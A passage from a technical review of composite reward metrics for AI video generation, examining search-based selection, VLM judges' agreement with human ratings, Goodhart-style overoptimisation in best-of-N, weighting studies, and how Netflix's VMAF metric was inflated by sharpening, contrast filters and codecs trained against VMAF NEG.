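Fine-tuning had much less effect on this reward. VideoDPO had raised VideoCrafter2's VBench total, but it left the model's calibrated reward on high-motion prompts almost unchanged, at 0.335 compared with 0.337 before. Whether VideoDPO improved the generator therefore depends on which composite score is used. Adding the search raised the calibrated reward to 0.359.

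None of these figures is evidence of better video. A good search raises whatever score it is given, including a bad one.

### Scores from the judges

Oshima and colleagues next had Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o each score, from 1 to 10, the clips found by searching with the reward fitted to that model. The scores rose as the search considered more candidates. This is stronger evidence than a rise in the reward, because the judges scored no clips during the search. The search could have favoured clips that scored too high on the six metrics and poorly with the judges, but on average it did not.

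However, the same judges had also supplied the ratings used to fit the weights, on the same prompts. Any fault that a judge consistently overlooks could have influenced the weights and then gone unnoticed again in the test, so higher scores from that judge don't rule out such faults.

### A reward model outside the fit

VideoScore is a more independent check, because it was trained on human ratings and wasn't used to fit the weights. He, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *VIDEOSCORE*, trained it on 33,600 generated clips that 20 raters had scored on five aspects, plus 4,000 real clips that automatically got full marks. The generated clips came from 11 generators, none of which was Latte.

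The next table gives VideoScore's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, for Latte's clips on the MSRVTT prompts. The search used eight candidates, with weights fitted on three prompt sets.

| Aspect | No search | MSRVTT weights | DEVIL-medium weights | DEVIL-high weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 2.32 | 2.50 | 2.49 | 2.36 |
| Temporal consistency | 2.01 | 2.27 | 2.26 | 2.03 |
| Dynamic degree | 2.91 | 2.88 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
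| Match with the prompt | 2.67 | 2.74 | 2.73 | 2.68 |
| Factual consistency | 2.07 | 2.28 | 2.31 | 2.10 |
| Average | 2.40 | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.42 |

Four of the five aspects improved, by up to 0.26 points. The DEVIL-medium weights transferred well, but the DEVIL-high weights produced only a small fraction of the gain, so the choice of weights can matter.

Dynamic degree fell slightly under all three sets of weights. A drop of 0.03 over 30 prompts could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if the reward still favoured steadiness a little too much. VideoScore is also a crude measure of motion. Its training ratings were lopsided on this aspect, unlike on the other four. When He and colleagues tested it on pairs of clips from VBench, it matched people's choice of the more dynamic clip 68.0% of the time, compared with 84.2% for a simple measure of the difference between frames. The true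 loss of motion could be larger than 0.03 suggests, and comparing the clips' optical flow before and after the search would be a better test.

VideoScore is also limited by its age. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it performed at chance on pairs from newer generators, so its scores are stronger evidence about Latte than they would be about Wan 2.1.

### Three human raters

The most direct evidence comes from three people who compared pairs of clips, one from best-of-64 and the other from the search with eight candidates and lookahead, which used fewer network evaluations. They preferred the clips from the lookahead search overall for every generator and prompt set tested. They also preferred those clips to ones made without any search.

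Both clips in the main comparison were selected with the same calibrated reward, but the search optimised it further. The raters' preference for the search's clip therefore suggests that, up to this point, optimising the reward more strongly still produced videos that people liked better. This is some evidence against reward hacking. But there were only three raters, and the paper doesn't include their instructions, so it is unclear whether they were told to look at motion, for example.

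The comparison also provides little evidence about the value of fitting the weights. To test that, Oshima and colleagues needed to run the same search with equal weights and have people compare the results. Their closest test, a best-of-64 comparison, compared the fitted reward only with single metrics. Selecting by smoothness or subject consistency alone often gave clips with little motion, and selecting by dynamic degree alone often gave inconsistent ones. An unweighted average of all six metrics might have avoided the same faults.

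Plain selection can also go wrong with a learned reward, as *Flash-BoN* (2026) found for still images. When a program selected images with the reward model ImageReward, the score rose from 0.331 to about 1.22 within the first batch and then stayed flat. The selected images tended towards one narrow style, whatever the prompt.

### Can the judge stand in for people?

Oshima and colleagues checked their judges against TVGE, a data set of human ratings from *Towards A Better Metric for Text-to-Video Generation* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 2,543 clips from five early generators. Ten people rated each clip for quality and for its match with the prompt. Gemini's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.49 and GPT-4o's at 0.51.

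These correlations are respectable for the time. On the same data, CLIP similarity reached 0.34 for the match with the prompt, and DOVER, an established metric, reached 0.36 for quality. A purpose-built quality score from Wu and colleagues reached 0.50. But a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. People's ratings of prompt match and quality also correlated at only 0.22, so a single number can't represent both well. Oshima and colleagues do not say which of the two ratings they used.

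The data set also can't show whether a judge picks the better of two clips from the same generator. With 2,543 clips, five generators and about 500 prompts, each generator has roughly one clip per prompt. Some of the agreement probably comes from the judges recognising which generators are better overall.

He and colleagues report more detailed and less favourable results. They had the same two families of models score each aspect separately, then correlated those scores with people's. One of their data sets, from EvalCrafter, has 2,541 clips from the same five generators as TVGE, so the two sets probably share most of their clips.

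| Data set and aspect | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| EvalCrafter: match with the prompt | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| EvalCrafter: visual quality | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| EvalCrafter: temporal consistency | −0.24 | 0.13 |
| VideoScore's test set: match with the prompt | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| VideoScore's test set: visual quality | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| VideoScore's test set: temporal consistency | −0.17 | 0.18 |
| VideoScore's test set: dynamic degree | 0.18 | 0.28 |

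On temporal consistency, Gemini tended to give higher scores to the clips people rated lower, in both data sets. An overall correlation of 0.49 could easily hide this, because good agreement about the prompt would offset it. Oshima and colleagues used different instructions and possibly a later version of Gemini, so their judge may have done better. Even so, consistency between frames is one of the main things a video reward should measure accurately.

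The fitted reward doesn't necessarily inherit this fault. It is a sum of six metrics with weights of zero or more, so it can't reward inconsistency directly. That may be why temporal consistency improved in VideoScore's ratings even though Gemini seems bad at judging it.

### Three misjudged clips

Oshima and colleagues also looked at the 5% of TVGE clips on which Gemini and people disagreed most, and show three of them:

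| Prompt | Gemini (out of 10) | People (out of 5) | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sign with the words "KEEP OFF THE GRASS" | 2 | 4.5 | Too strict about the lettering |
| Four friends with six sandwiches and two bottles of juice | 8 | 1.5 | Too lenient about the numbers |
| A girl in colourful glasses, with her hair in the breeze | 8 | 1.2 | Overlooked her missing arms |

They describe such mistakes as subtle and report no critical failures. That is hard to accept for the third clip, because most viewers would notice at once that a person has no arms.

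Overrating a clip is also worse than underrating one when a program optimises the score. If the judge underrates a good clip, the program usually finds another, but overrating a bad clip makes the program more likely to choose it, and a stronger search will find more of these clips. Two of the three mistakes are overratings.

Oshima and colleagues conclude from the correlations that optimising for the judges is a valid way to improve quality as people see it, and not merely "gaming" the metrics. The correlations support a weaker claim, that among ordinary clips, those the judge scores higher tend to be better. They don't show that this holds for clips a program has selected for their high scores. The search also optimised a reward fitted to the judge's score rather than the score itself, which adds another step where agreement can be lost.

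### What two correlations say about a third

If the reward correlates at $a$ with the judge, and the judge at $b$ with people, it doesn't follow that the reward agrees with people.

Scale all three scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward $X$ then splits into a part that follows the judge's score $J$ and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it, and so do people's ratings $Y$:

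$$X=aJ+\sqrt{1-a^2}\;e_1,\qquad Y=bJ+\sqrt{1-b^2}\;e_2$$

Multiplying the two and taking the average gives the correlation between the reward and people:

$$c=ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\text{corr}(e_1,e_2)$$

The correlation between the remainders can be anything from −1 to 1, so $c$ can lie anywhere within $ab\pm\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$. If $b=0.49$, as in the TVGE comparison, and $a=0.5$, a value chosen only for illustration, this interval is $0.245\pm0.755$, so $c$ can range from −0.51 to 1.0.

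The extremes are unlikely. If the remainders are uncorrelated, $c$ is 0.245, but a correlation of about −0.32 between them would bring $c$ down to zero. This could happen if people dislike a kind of jerky movement that the judge misses but that raises a clip's dynamic degree score. A positive $c$ is certain only if $a^2+b^2$ is greater than 1. With $b=0.49$, the reward would have to correlate with the judge at more than 0.87.

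The calculation also assumes that all three correlations come from the same clips. Oshima and colleagues measured the reward's agreement with the judge on clips from Latte, but the judge's agreement with people on clips from other generators.

Having people rate some of the clips used for the fit would avoid the problem. With 400 independent clips, the standard error of $c$ would be about 0.05, small enough to distinguish 0.245 from zero. Like those ratings, the three raters' comparisons are valuable because they link the reward to people without relying on the judge.

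### The expected gain from best-of-N

Even a reliable estimate of $c$ predicts the effect of selection only under further assumptions. The usual one is that reward and human ratings are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell curves and the average rating rises in a straight line with the reward. The earlier formula for the gain from best-of-$N$ then carries over to people's ratings as $c\,\sigma_Y\,m_N$, where $\sigma_Y$ is their standard deviation for one prompt and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. In units of $\sigma_Y$, the gains are:

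| $N$ | $m_N$ | $c=0.49$ | $c=0.245$ | $c=-0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.15 | 0.57 | −0.23 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.59 | 0.79 | −0.32 |

The second column of gains assumes that the remainders are unrelated. In that case, selecting with the fitted reward produces half the gain of selecting with the judge directly, so the search has to find more extreme clips to make up the difference.

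Under this model, the videos keep improving however hard a program optimises the reward, as long as $c$ is positive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives a similar prediction for a reward that equals true quality plus independent normal noise, but in its experiments true quality rose and then fell. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that the prediction of continued improvement still holds if normal errors depend on quality, provided that quality varies more than the errors do. The decline in true quality therefore comes mainly from departures from the normal model.

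### Why the top of the ranking matters

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work with a formula for best-of-N that doesn't need bell curves. Rank all possible clips for a prompt by reward, from $u=0$ for the lowest to $u=1$ for the highest, and write $Q(u)$ for the average true quality at rank $u$. The expected quality of the chosen clip is

$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

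The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ weights each rank $u$ by how often the winner comes from it. For $N=64$, the winner comes from the top 1% nearly half the time, but that 1% has little influence on a correlation.

A made-up example shows how far apart the two can be. Let quality equal the rank, so that $Q(u)=u$, except that the top 1% consists of worthless clips with $Q(u)=0$. The correlation between rank and quality is still 0.94. But the integral gives

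$$V_N=\frac{N}{N+1}\,0.99^{N+1}$$

which is 0.49 for a random clip, 0.81 for best-of-8, 0.51 for best-of-64 and 0.08 for best-of-256. An excellent correlation is compatible with a best-of-64 that is hardly better than choosing at random. Oshima and colleagues' fit would be unlikely to detect such a defect, because 64 clips per prompt contain on average fewer than one from the top 1%.

Gui and colleagues also worked out which kinds of error cause a decline, assuming that true quality has an upper limit. With independent normal errors, quality keeps rising towards that limit. With Laplace errors, which are more often large, quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, which are extreme more often still, the highest scores eventually become unrelated to quality, and the chosen clip is no better than average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds that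 errors following a power law can make a measure and its goal negatively correlated at the measure's highest values.

The composite reward here has bounded or heavily compressed components, so huge errors are less of a concern than errors whose size depends on the quality of the clip. Gui and colleagues show that if errors vary most among bad clips, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than random selection, because the highest scores then go to bad clips whose errors happened to raise their scores. In one of their simulations, this happened even though the reward ordered up to 83% of pairs correctly. Video metrics have errors that depend on the clip in this way. For example, a frozen clip gets a perfect consistency score because nothing in it moves.

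Gui and colleagues found such declines to be rare in real sets of answers from language models. The three raters' preferences suggest that the calibrated reward hadn't reached the point of decline with eight candidates and lookahead, but nobody has reported human comparisons at increasing levels of search, which would show whether the benefit starts to shrink. Fine-tuning can over-optimise a reward. In *CoRe* (2026), a frozen reward model's score rose from 0.636 to 0.742 during training while dynamic degree fell from 68.06 to 27.78.

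## How much the weights matter: three tests from 2026

Oshima and colleagues did not test their fitted reward against an equal-weight average. Three papers from 2026 help to narrow down how much fitting the weights adds. Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *VA-Judger*, combined seven metrics with equal weights. Wang (2026), in *VidRouteBench*, fitted weights for twelve scores to viewers' choices. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, tried 231 sets of weights on the same three scores. (These are not the Huang and Wu teams behind VBench and TVGE.)

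The papers differ in ways that limit any comparison of their numbers:

| | Huang and colleagues | Wang | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | Clips with sound | Clips made from text prompts | Clips that continue a given image |
| Scores combined | Seven metrics of picture, sound and text | VideoReward's scores and simple image statistics | Three scores from a VLM judge |
| Human judgement | Which of two clips is better | Which of two clips is better | Ratings of three qualities |
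| What the scores had to rank | Clips | Clips | Generators |

### Equal votes among seven metrics

Huang and colleagues tested metrics on 1,150 pairs of clips for which people had chosen the better one. In 400 pairs, one clip was clearly better. In another 250, the same generator made both clips for the same prompt, as in best-of-N selection. The remaining 500 came from five commercial generators, including Veo 3.1 and Sora 2.

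They combined the metrics in two ways. In a majority vote, each metric votes for the clip it scores higher. A z-score vote also takes into account how much higher. With $s_m(x)$ for the score of clip $x$ on metric $m$, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ for that metric's mean and standard deviation, the clip with the larger

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{m=1}^{7}\frac{s_m(x)-\mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

wins. (The sign is reversed for the one metric on which lower is better.) The means cancel when two clips are compared, so this is a weighted sum in which each metric's weight is $1/\sigma_m$. This gives every metric the same influence.

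| Score | Easy | Same generator | Commercial generators | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio quality (weakest of the seven) | 58.50% | 50.00% | 44.00% | 50.35% |
| VideoReward | 62.25% | 53.20% | 48.40% | 54.26% |
| Javis Score (strongest of the seven) | 60.00% | 55.60% | 55.40% | 57.04% |
| Majority vote | 64.50% | 52.00% | 50.00% | 55.48% |
| Z-score vote | 67.00% | 58.00% | 52.40% | 58.70% |
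| VA-Judger (trained reward model) | 76.25% | 66.00% | 63.40% | 68.43% |

The z-score vote beats the best of its seven metrics by 1.66 percentage points, or about 19 pairs out of 1,150. Most of its advantage comes from the easy pairs. On the commercial generators, it does worse than Javis Score, which measures how well sound and picture fit together. On pairs from the same generator, it reaches 58%, but with only 250 pairs, the margin of error is about six points.

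Huang and colleagues did not fit any weights to human choices, although they had collected them for 9,146 pairs from the same generator. Their results for other metrics suggest that fitting could have reduced agreement with people if the training pairs were unlike the test pairs. One measure of audio production quality agreed with people on 64.25% of the easy pairs but only 36.20% of the commercial ones. CLAP, which compares the sound with the prompt, agreed with them on 51.25% of the easy pairs and 66.20% of the commercial ones. Fitting to the easy pairs would have favored production quality and given CLAP almost no weight, so the fitted weights would probably have done worse than equal weights on the commercial generators.

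CLAP did slightly better than VA-Judger on the commercial generators, but it was not among the seven metrics in the vote. The vote therefore failed there partly because of which metrics it included. The omission is easier to see in hindsight, since CLAP was one of 32 metrics tested and had looked useless on the easy pairs.

VA-Judger is a reward model built on Qwen3-Omni, a network that takes in video, sound and text together. Before training, that network agreed with people on 57.83% of all pairs, about as often as the z-score vote, so access to the whole clip wasn't enough to beat the vote. Training added more than ten points. But VA-Judger's lead over the vote doesn't measure what a better set of weights could achieve, because VA-Judger, unlike the vote, had richer input and learned from thousands of human choices.

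### Twelve scores fitted to viewers' choices

Wang studied how to pick a generator for each prompt on a limited budget, which required a single quality score for each clip. Wang took the human choices from VideoGen-RewardBench, the test set Liu and colleagues built for VideoReward. They formed 26,500 pairs of clips by modern generators from an existing collection, VideoGen-Eval. Annotators compared the clips on VideoReward's three qualities and overall. Wang used 3,060 of the overall choices, leaving out ties.

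Four of the twelve scores are VideoReward's three separate scores and their sum. Three more use the image-text network SigLIP2 to measure how well the frames match the prompt, and five are simple statistics such as sharpness. Wang standardised all twelve and fitted the weights by logistic regression on the differences between two clips' scores, the same Bradley-Terry approach as in VisionReward.

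| Score | Weight |
|---|---|
| VideoReward: text alignment | 0.600 |
| VideoReward: sum of its three scores | 0.461 |
| Contrast | 0.201 |
| VideoReward: motion quality | 0.194 |
| Consistency between frames | 0.174 |
| Motion between frames | 0.174 |
| VideoReward: visual quality | 0.130 |
| Sharpness | 0.103 |
| Colourfulness | 0.095 |
| SigLIP2 match with the prompt, average over frames | 0.071 |
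| SigLIP2 match, minimum and spread | 0 |

Wang tested the fit by cross-validation, leaving out a fifth of the prompts at a time, which kept each prompt's clips together. A clip appears in 3.6 pairs on average, so if the program had split the pairs at random, many of the test clips would also have been used in the fit.

The fitted score picked the preferred clip in 68.7% of pairs, plus or minus 2.6 points. The best single score, VideoReward's sum, did so in 66.2%. The gain of 2.5 points, or about 77 of the 3,060 pairs, is about as large as the stated uncertainty. We can't tell from that uncertainty whether the gain is real, because a difficult group of prompts would lower both accuracies at once. The uncertainty of the difference would be more informative, but the paper doesn't give it.

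The baseline, a plain sum of VideoReward's three scores, is already a composite reward with equal weights. None of the three scores exceeded 60% alone, but their sum reached 66.2%. Summing them therefore added at least six points, while fitting the weights and including eight more scores added only 2.5 in total. VideoReward had already learned from people's choices, so this small gain is weak evidence of how much fitting could help a set of crude metrics.

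(VideoReward had reached 73.6% on the full test set, so the pairs in this subset may be harder. Leaving out ties also raises the figures. With ties included, Liu and colleagues measured 61.3% on the full set, where random guessing gets 41.9%.)

As in VisionReward, Wang allowed no negative weights, so that a generator could not gain by doing worse on one of the scores. This safeguard works only if the scores can vary separately, but the program computes motion as one minus consistency, so when one rises the other falls by the same amount. If more motion counts as better, the two scores' equal weights make these changes cancel, and neither score affects the target. If less motion counts as better, the two are the same score entered twice, and stillness has a combined weight of 0.348. The second reading is more likely, because a fitting program tends to give identical scores identical weights,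 while opposite scores would get equal weights only by coincidence.

VideoReward's sum causes a similar problem, since its weight of 0.461 is effectively shared among the three scores it adds up. If those scores vary equally and independently, the sum adds about 0.27 to the weight of each, giving 0.87 for text alignment, 0.46 for motion quality and 0.40 for visual quality. Text alignment then has about twice the weight of either of the others. For later experiments with different weights, Wang removed the sum, the motion score and one of the SigLIP2 scores as redundant.

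The fitted target was also used to evaluate best-of-four selection. VideoReward's sum chose among four clips for the same prompt, and the winner scored 0.35 to 0.52 higher on the target than a random clip, depending on the generator. By the formula behind the fit, viewers should prefer the winner to a random clip 59% to 63% of the time. Wang points out that the selector and the target are different scores, but VideoReward supplies 63% of the target's total weight. The target's standard deviation among clips for one prompt is 0.42, so even a selector that ranked clips exactly as the target does would gain only about 0.43 on average. The two scores therefore evidently agree closely. Wang had not yet checked with people whether the selected clips are better.

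### 231 ways to weight three scores

*WorldReasonBench* gives a generator an image and an instruction, such as a hand about to pull away a tablecloth, and tests whether the video shows what would happen next. A VLM judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scores each video from 1 to 5 on reasoning quality $s_r$, temporal consistency $s_c$ and visual aesthetics $s_a$. The total is

$$S=0.4\,s_r+0.3\,s_c+0.3\,s_a$$

Wu and colleagues chose these weights themselves, then tested how much they matter. They varied the weights in steps of 0.05, keeping their sum at 1, which gives 231 combinations. For each combination, they ranked eleven generators and compared that ranking with one based on human ratings.

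| Weights (reasoning, consistency, aesthetics) | Spearman correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 (the paper's choice) | 0.973 |
| Equal | 0.973 |
| Reasoning only | 0.982 |
| Aesthetics only | 0.982 |
| Consistency only | 0.809 |
| 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 (best of the 231) | 1.000 |

The median correlation was 0.973, and two thirds of the combinations reached at least 0.95. With eleven generators, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation by only 0.009, so most of these differences amount to a swap or two. The perfect score in the last row is weak evidence for those weights, because it is the best of 231 attempts on eleven data points.

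Large differences between generators explain much of this stability. People ranked all six commercial systems above the five open ones. A score that separated these two groups but ordered the systems within each at random would reach 0.75 on average. Consistency alone reaches 0.809, which is only a little better. A likely reason is that a video can be perfectly consistent even if what the prompt asks for never happens.

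The judge's three scores also tend to rise and fall together. Across videos, reasoning correlates at 0.77 with consistency and at 0.74 with aesthetics, so changing the weights mostly shifts weight between similar scores. When Wu and colleagues asked for each score in a separate query, the correlation between reasoning and consistency fell to 0.38, but accuracy on pairs of videos, excluding ties, also fell, from 67.6% to 64.6%.

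That 67.6% comes from the same weights that gave a correlation of 0.973 for whole generators. The experiment therefore supports using almost any sensible weights on a leaderboard, but provides much less evidence about choosing clips. It also can't show which weights match people's overall preferences, because the annotators rated the three qualities separately and Wu and colleagues combined those ratings with the same 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 weights to derive the human ranking.

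Rankings were similarly stable in two other benchmarks. *HumanScore* combines how often, how badly and for how long a movement looks wrong, and its ranking of four generators stayed the same whatever the weights. In *WorldJen*, an equal-weight average of up to 16 VLM-judged dimensions put six generators in the same order as people did, so fitting the weights could not improve the ranking.

### Conflicting scores and missing information

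How much a change of weights matters depends on how the scores relate to each other. Suppose that one developer gives two standardised scores equal weight, and another gives the first score four times the weight of the second. The correlation between their two composite rewards is then:

| Correlation between the two scores | Correlation between the two composites |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.86 |
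| −0.4 | 0.74 |
| −0.8 | 0.49 |

The scores in *WorldReasonBench* belong near the top of this table, while motion and consistency belong near the bottom because DEVIL measured correlations of about −0.9 between the two. The stable rankings in *WorldReasonBench* therefore don't show that the weight on dynamic degree is unimportant. When scores are this opposed, two developers who use the same metrics but weight them differently can select quite different clips.

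Better weights also can't make up for what the metrics fail to measure. If every metric favours the clip that people reject, no non-negative weights will make the other clip score higher. A weighted sum adds each score separately, so it can't make one quality count only when another is present. Huang and colleagues give the example of a clip that shows the wrong event but has sound in perfect time with the picture. The timing still adds its full score to the sum, though a viewer may not care about it at all.

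A fairer test of fitting would compare equal and fitted weights for the same metrics on new pairs from a single generator. The 9,146 choices behind VA-Judger would be enough to fit the weights for its seven metrics, but the 250 single-generator test pairs are too few to reliably detect a gain as small as the 2.5 points in *VidRouteBench*.

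## A fitted metric that was widely optimised against: Netflix's VMAF

Video Multi-method Assessment Fusion (VMAF) compares a compressed video with the original and predicts how good viewers will find the compressed copy, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Although VMAF does not score generated video, Netflix built it much as a developer builds a calibrated reward, by fitting a combination of simpler metrics to viewers' ratings, and the video industry then optimised against it for years.

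By 2020, companies were using VMAF to optimise a significant share of internet video traffic, according to *Perceptual Video Quality Prediction Emphasizing Chroma Distortions* (2020). The Alliance for Open Media, the industry group behind the AV1 video format, has made the software in Netflix's *VMAF* repository the standard tool for computing metrics in its tests. A flaw in VMAF can therefore affect which encoders (programs that compress video) seem best and how developers tune them.

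### Six features and a regression

VMAF computes six numbers for each frame. Four come from visual information fidelity (VIF), measured at four levels of detail. The fifth is the detail loss metric (DLM), and the sixth is the difference between neighbouring frames, a simple measure of motion.

VIF estimates how much of the original's information a viewer can still get from the copy. Li (2020), in *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, a Netflix memo, explains the calculation. VIF treats each small patch of the copy as the original patch multiplied by a gain $g$, plus some noise. Compression blurs the picture and brings $g$ below 1, while raising the contrast of the original by half gives $g=1.5$. Write $x$ for the strength of the original signal and $n$ for the noise in the copy, both relative to the noise in human vision. For a single patch, the formula becomes

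$$\text{VIF}=\frac{\log\big(1+\frac{g^2x}{1+n}\big)}{\log(1+x)}$$

An identical copy has $g=1$ and $n=0$, so it scores 1. If $x=10$ and compression leaves $g=0.8$ and $n=1$, the copy scores 0.60. Raising its contrast by half changes $g$ to 1.2 and $n$ to 2.25, and the score rises to 0.71. The boost restores no lost detail and amplifies the noise, but the score rises because, in the model, a stronger signal is easier to see.

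DLM compares the fine detail in the two pictures. If $O$ is the detail at one point of the original and $T$ the detail at the same point of the copy, DLM credits the copy with

$$R=\begin{cases}T & \text{if the change looks like a contrast boost}\\ \text{clip}_{[0,1]}(T/O)\cdot O & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where clip limits the ratio to between 0 and 1. A change looks like a contrast boost if horizontal and vertical detail have grown in almost the same proportion. Normally the copy can't get credit for more detail than the original had, but with a contrast boost it can, and DLM then exceeds 1. The designers of DLM added this exception deliberately, so VMAF's later weakness began as a feature of its parts.

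Support-vector regression, a machine-learning method, converts the six numbers into a score. It fits a curve to rated examples and ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance. Because the curve can bend, the effect of one feature can depend on the others, which isn't possible with linear weights such as those EvalCrafter fitted to ratings of generated video. Only one of the six features compares frames over time, and *SpatioTemporal Feature Integration and Model Fusion for Full Reference Video Quality Assessment* (Bampis, Li and Bovik, 2018) argues that VMAF makes too little use of information about changes over time.

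The ratings came from viewers who watched ten-second clips from Netflix's catalogue and graded them from "bad" to "excellent", according to Fora Soft, a video software company citing Netflix's documentation. "Bad" corresponds to a VMAF score of about 20 and "excellent" to 100. The standard model predicts ratings for a 1080p screen viewed from a distance of three times its height. Netflix designed VMAF for films and television programmes degraded by compression and resizing. Streaming Media's coverage of the launch showed that, on Netflix's own test files, VMAF scores followed viewers' ratings much more closely than the older metric PSNR-HVS did.

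Netflix also provides error bars for VMAF scores, which developers of calibrated rewards rarely do. It refitted the regression many times on random resamples of the ratings and measured how much the predictions varied. In an example from the documentation, a clip scores 75.44, with a 95% interval from 72.99 to 77.39. The interval reflects how much the score depends on which ratings were sampled, but it doesn't capture error on kinds of video missing from the data, because every resample lacks them too.

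### Raising the score with contrast and sharpening

Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019), in *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, tested whether an encoder's developers could cheat in a comparison based on VMAF. Before compressing four videos, they altered them with two common image filters: the unsharp mask, which sharpens edges, and histogram equalisation, which spreads out the brightness levels to increase contrast. They used a program to search for settings that raised VMAF while barely changing SSIM, an older measure of similarity to the original.

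For a time-lapse of a bay, VMAF rose from 68 to 74 while SSIM fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. Sharpening did not raise the score of a video of a running crowd, although the contrast filter raised it slightly. A later paper from the same laboratory reports gains of 5–6%, though the gain in the bay example is nearly 9%. Zvezdakova and colleagues did not ask viewers to compare the videos, so their result shows that the two metrics disagreed, but not which was right.

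That later paper, *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021), tested more filters on 618 videos and tuned the settings for each. The most effective filter, which equalises contrast separately in each part of the picture, raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and by as much as 218.8%. These gains are relative to the score of the original video compared with itself, which is close to 100, so the largest gain implies a score above 300. The standard software caps scores at 100, so in an ordinary comparison a compressed video that scores 70 could gain at most 43%, which would still be enough to overturn most rankings.

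Siniukov and colleagues also asked 114 people to choose between versions of six videos. The altered versions scored 46% higher on VMAF on average, but viewers preferred the original in 58.3% of direct comparisons. Siniukov and colleagues interpret this as showing little visible difference overall, though it also suggests a mild preference for the original.

Among the individual filters, viewers' favourite was a form of tone mapping, which rebalances bright and dark areas. They ranked it above even the original, and ranked a combination of brightness correction and sharpening last. Yet VMAF scores rose by almost the same amount for both, an average of 37.0 for the tone mapping and 34.6 for the combination. The metric rose for enhancement in general, largely regardless of whether viewers liked the result.

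Google had already added a mode to libaom, an AV1 encoder, that sharpens frames before compressing them to raise VMAF. Deng, Han and Xu reported in 2020 that such preprocessing reduced the data needed for the same VMAF score by 37.91%, while improving only how the encoder allocates data reduced it by 4.69%, according to Siniukov and colleagues. Most of the apparent saving thus came from changing the picture, and it is real only if viewers like the sharpened picture as much as VMAF predicts.

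StreamingMeme's *SVT-AV1 adds VMAF tuning without runtime VMAF evaluation* reports that by June 2026 another AV1 encoder, SVT-AV1, had gained a similar mode. It applies sharpening and related filters without computing VMAF. Developers who know what a metric favours can therefore exploit it without running a search.

### VMAF NEG limits the credit

In July 2020, Netflix released VMAF NEG, short for "no enhancement gain". It caps the gain $g$ in VIF at 1 and stops DLM from crediting more detail than the original had. The regression itself stays the same. Li compared the two versions on a frame from a standard test video, with the cut-off at 100 switched off:

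| Frame | Standard VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast equalised | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed with libaom | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed with libaom's VMAF mode | 104.8 | 87.7 |

Standard VMAF scores libaom's VMAF mode almost ten points higher than ordinary compression, while NEG scores it almost six points lower. Yet Li found that the cap did not change how well scores agreed with viewers' ratings on two sets of compressed videos. Ordinary validation data therefore can't distinguish the two metrics, even though they differ by 65 points on a frame with equalised contrast.

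The cap also leaves some room for gaming, because compression lowers the gain $g$, and a moderate contrast boost can raise it again without exceeding the cap. In the earlier VIF example, raising the compressed copy's contrast by a quarter brings $g$ from 0.8 to exactly 1, where the cap has no effect, and the score rises from 0.60 to 0.66. Raising the contrast by half no longer helps, because the capped score is 0.59.

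This may explain part of what Siniukov and colleagues found when they attacked NEG on compressed videos. Combining brightness correction with sharpening raised the score by 5.93% on average, by up to 23.6%, and by more than 5% in 15 of 22 videos. Viewers had ranked the same combination last in the earlier test, though that test used settings meant to raise standard VMAF. NEG is much harder to exploit than the standard version, but a 5% gain can still change the result of a close comparison.

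### Training a decoder against NEG

The attacks so far used familiar filters with a few adjustable settings. Training a neural network gives the optimiser far more freedom. Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, trained three existing image codecs further to raise their NEG scores. Each codec has an encoder network that compresses an image and a decoder network that reconstructs it. A differentiable version of NEG let them train the networks as in reward-gradient fine-tuning.

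The table gives results for training only the decoder, with NEG measured on brightness. PSNR, in decibels, measures how closely the pixels match the original, and higher is better. The mixed goal gives NEG 80% of the weight and divides the rest equally between pixel error and MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM that works at several scales.

| Codec | Measure | Before | NEG only | Mixed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
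| Cheng2020 | NEG | 79.78 | 85.10 | 81.82 |
| | PSNR | 31.55 | 13.86 | 31.09 |
| Mbt2018 | NEG | 78.75 | 82.03 | 81.15 |
| | PSNR | 31.68 | 20.91 | 31.23 |
| TCM | NEG | 87.23 | 89.88 | 88.95 |
| | PSNR | 35.20 | 13.61 | 34.65 |

For Cheng2020, the fall in PSNR means that the typical pixel error rose from about 7 brightness levels out of 255 to about 52. A harmless change in brightness also lowers PSNR, so a low score alone wouldn't prove that the pictures look worse. But the images from Cheng2020 had visible horizontal lines and ringing around edges, and those from the other two codecs had a fine checkerboard pattern. NEG rose for all three codecs despite these defects, which is clear reward hacking.

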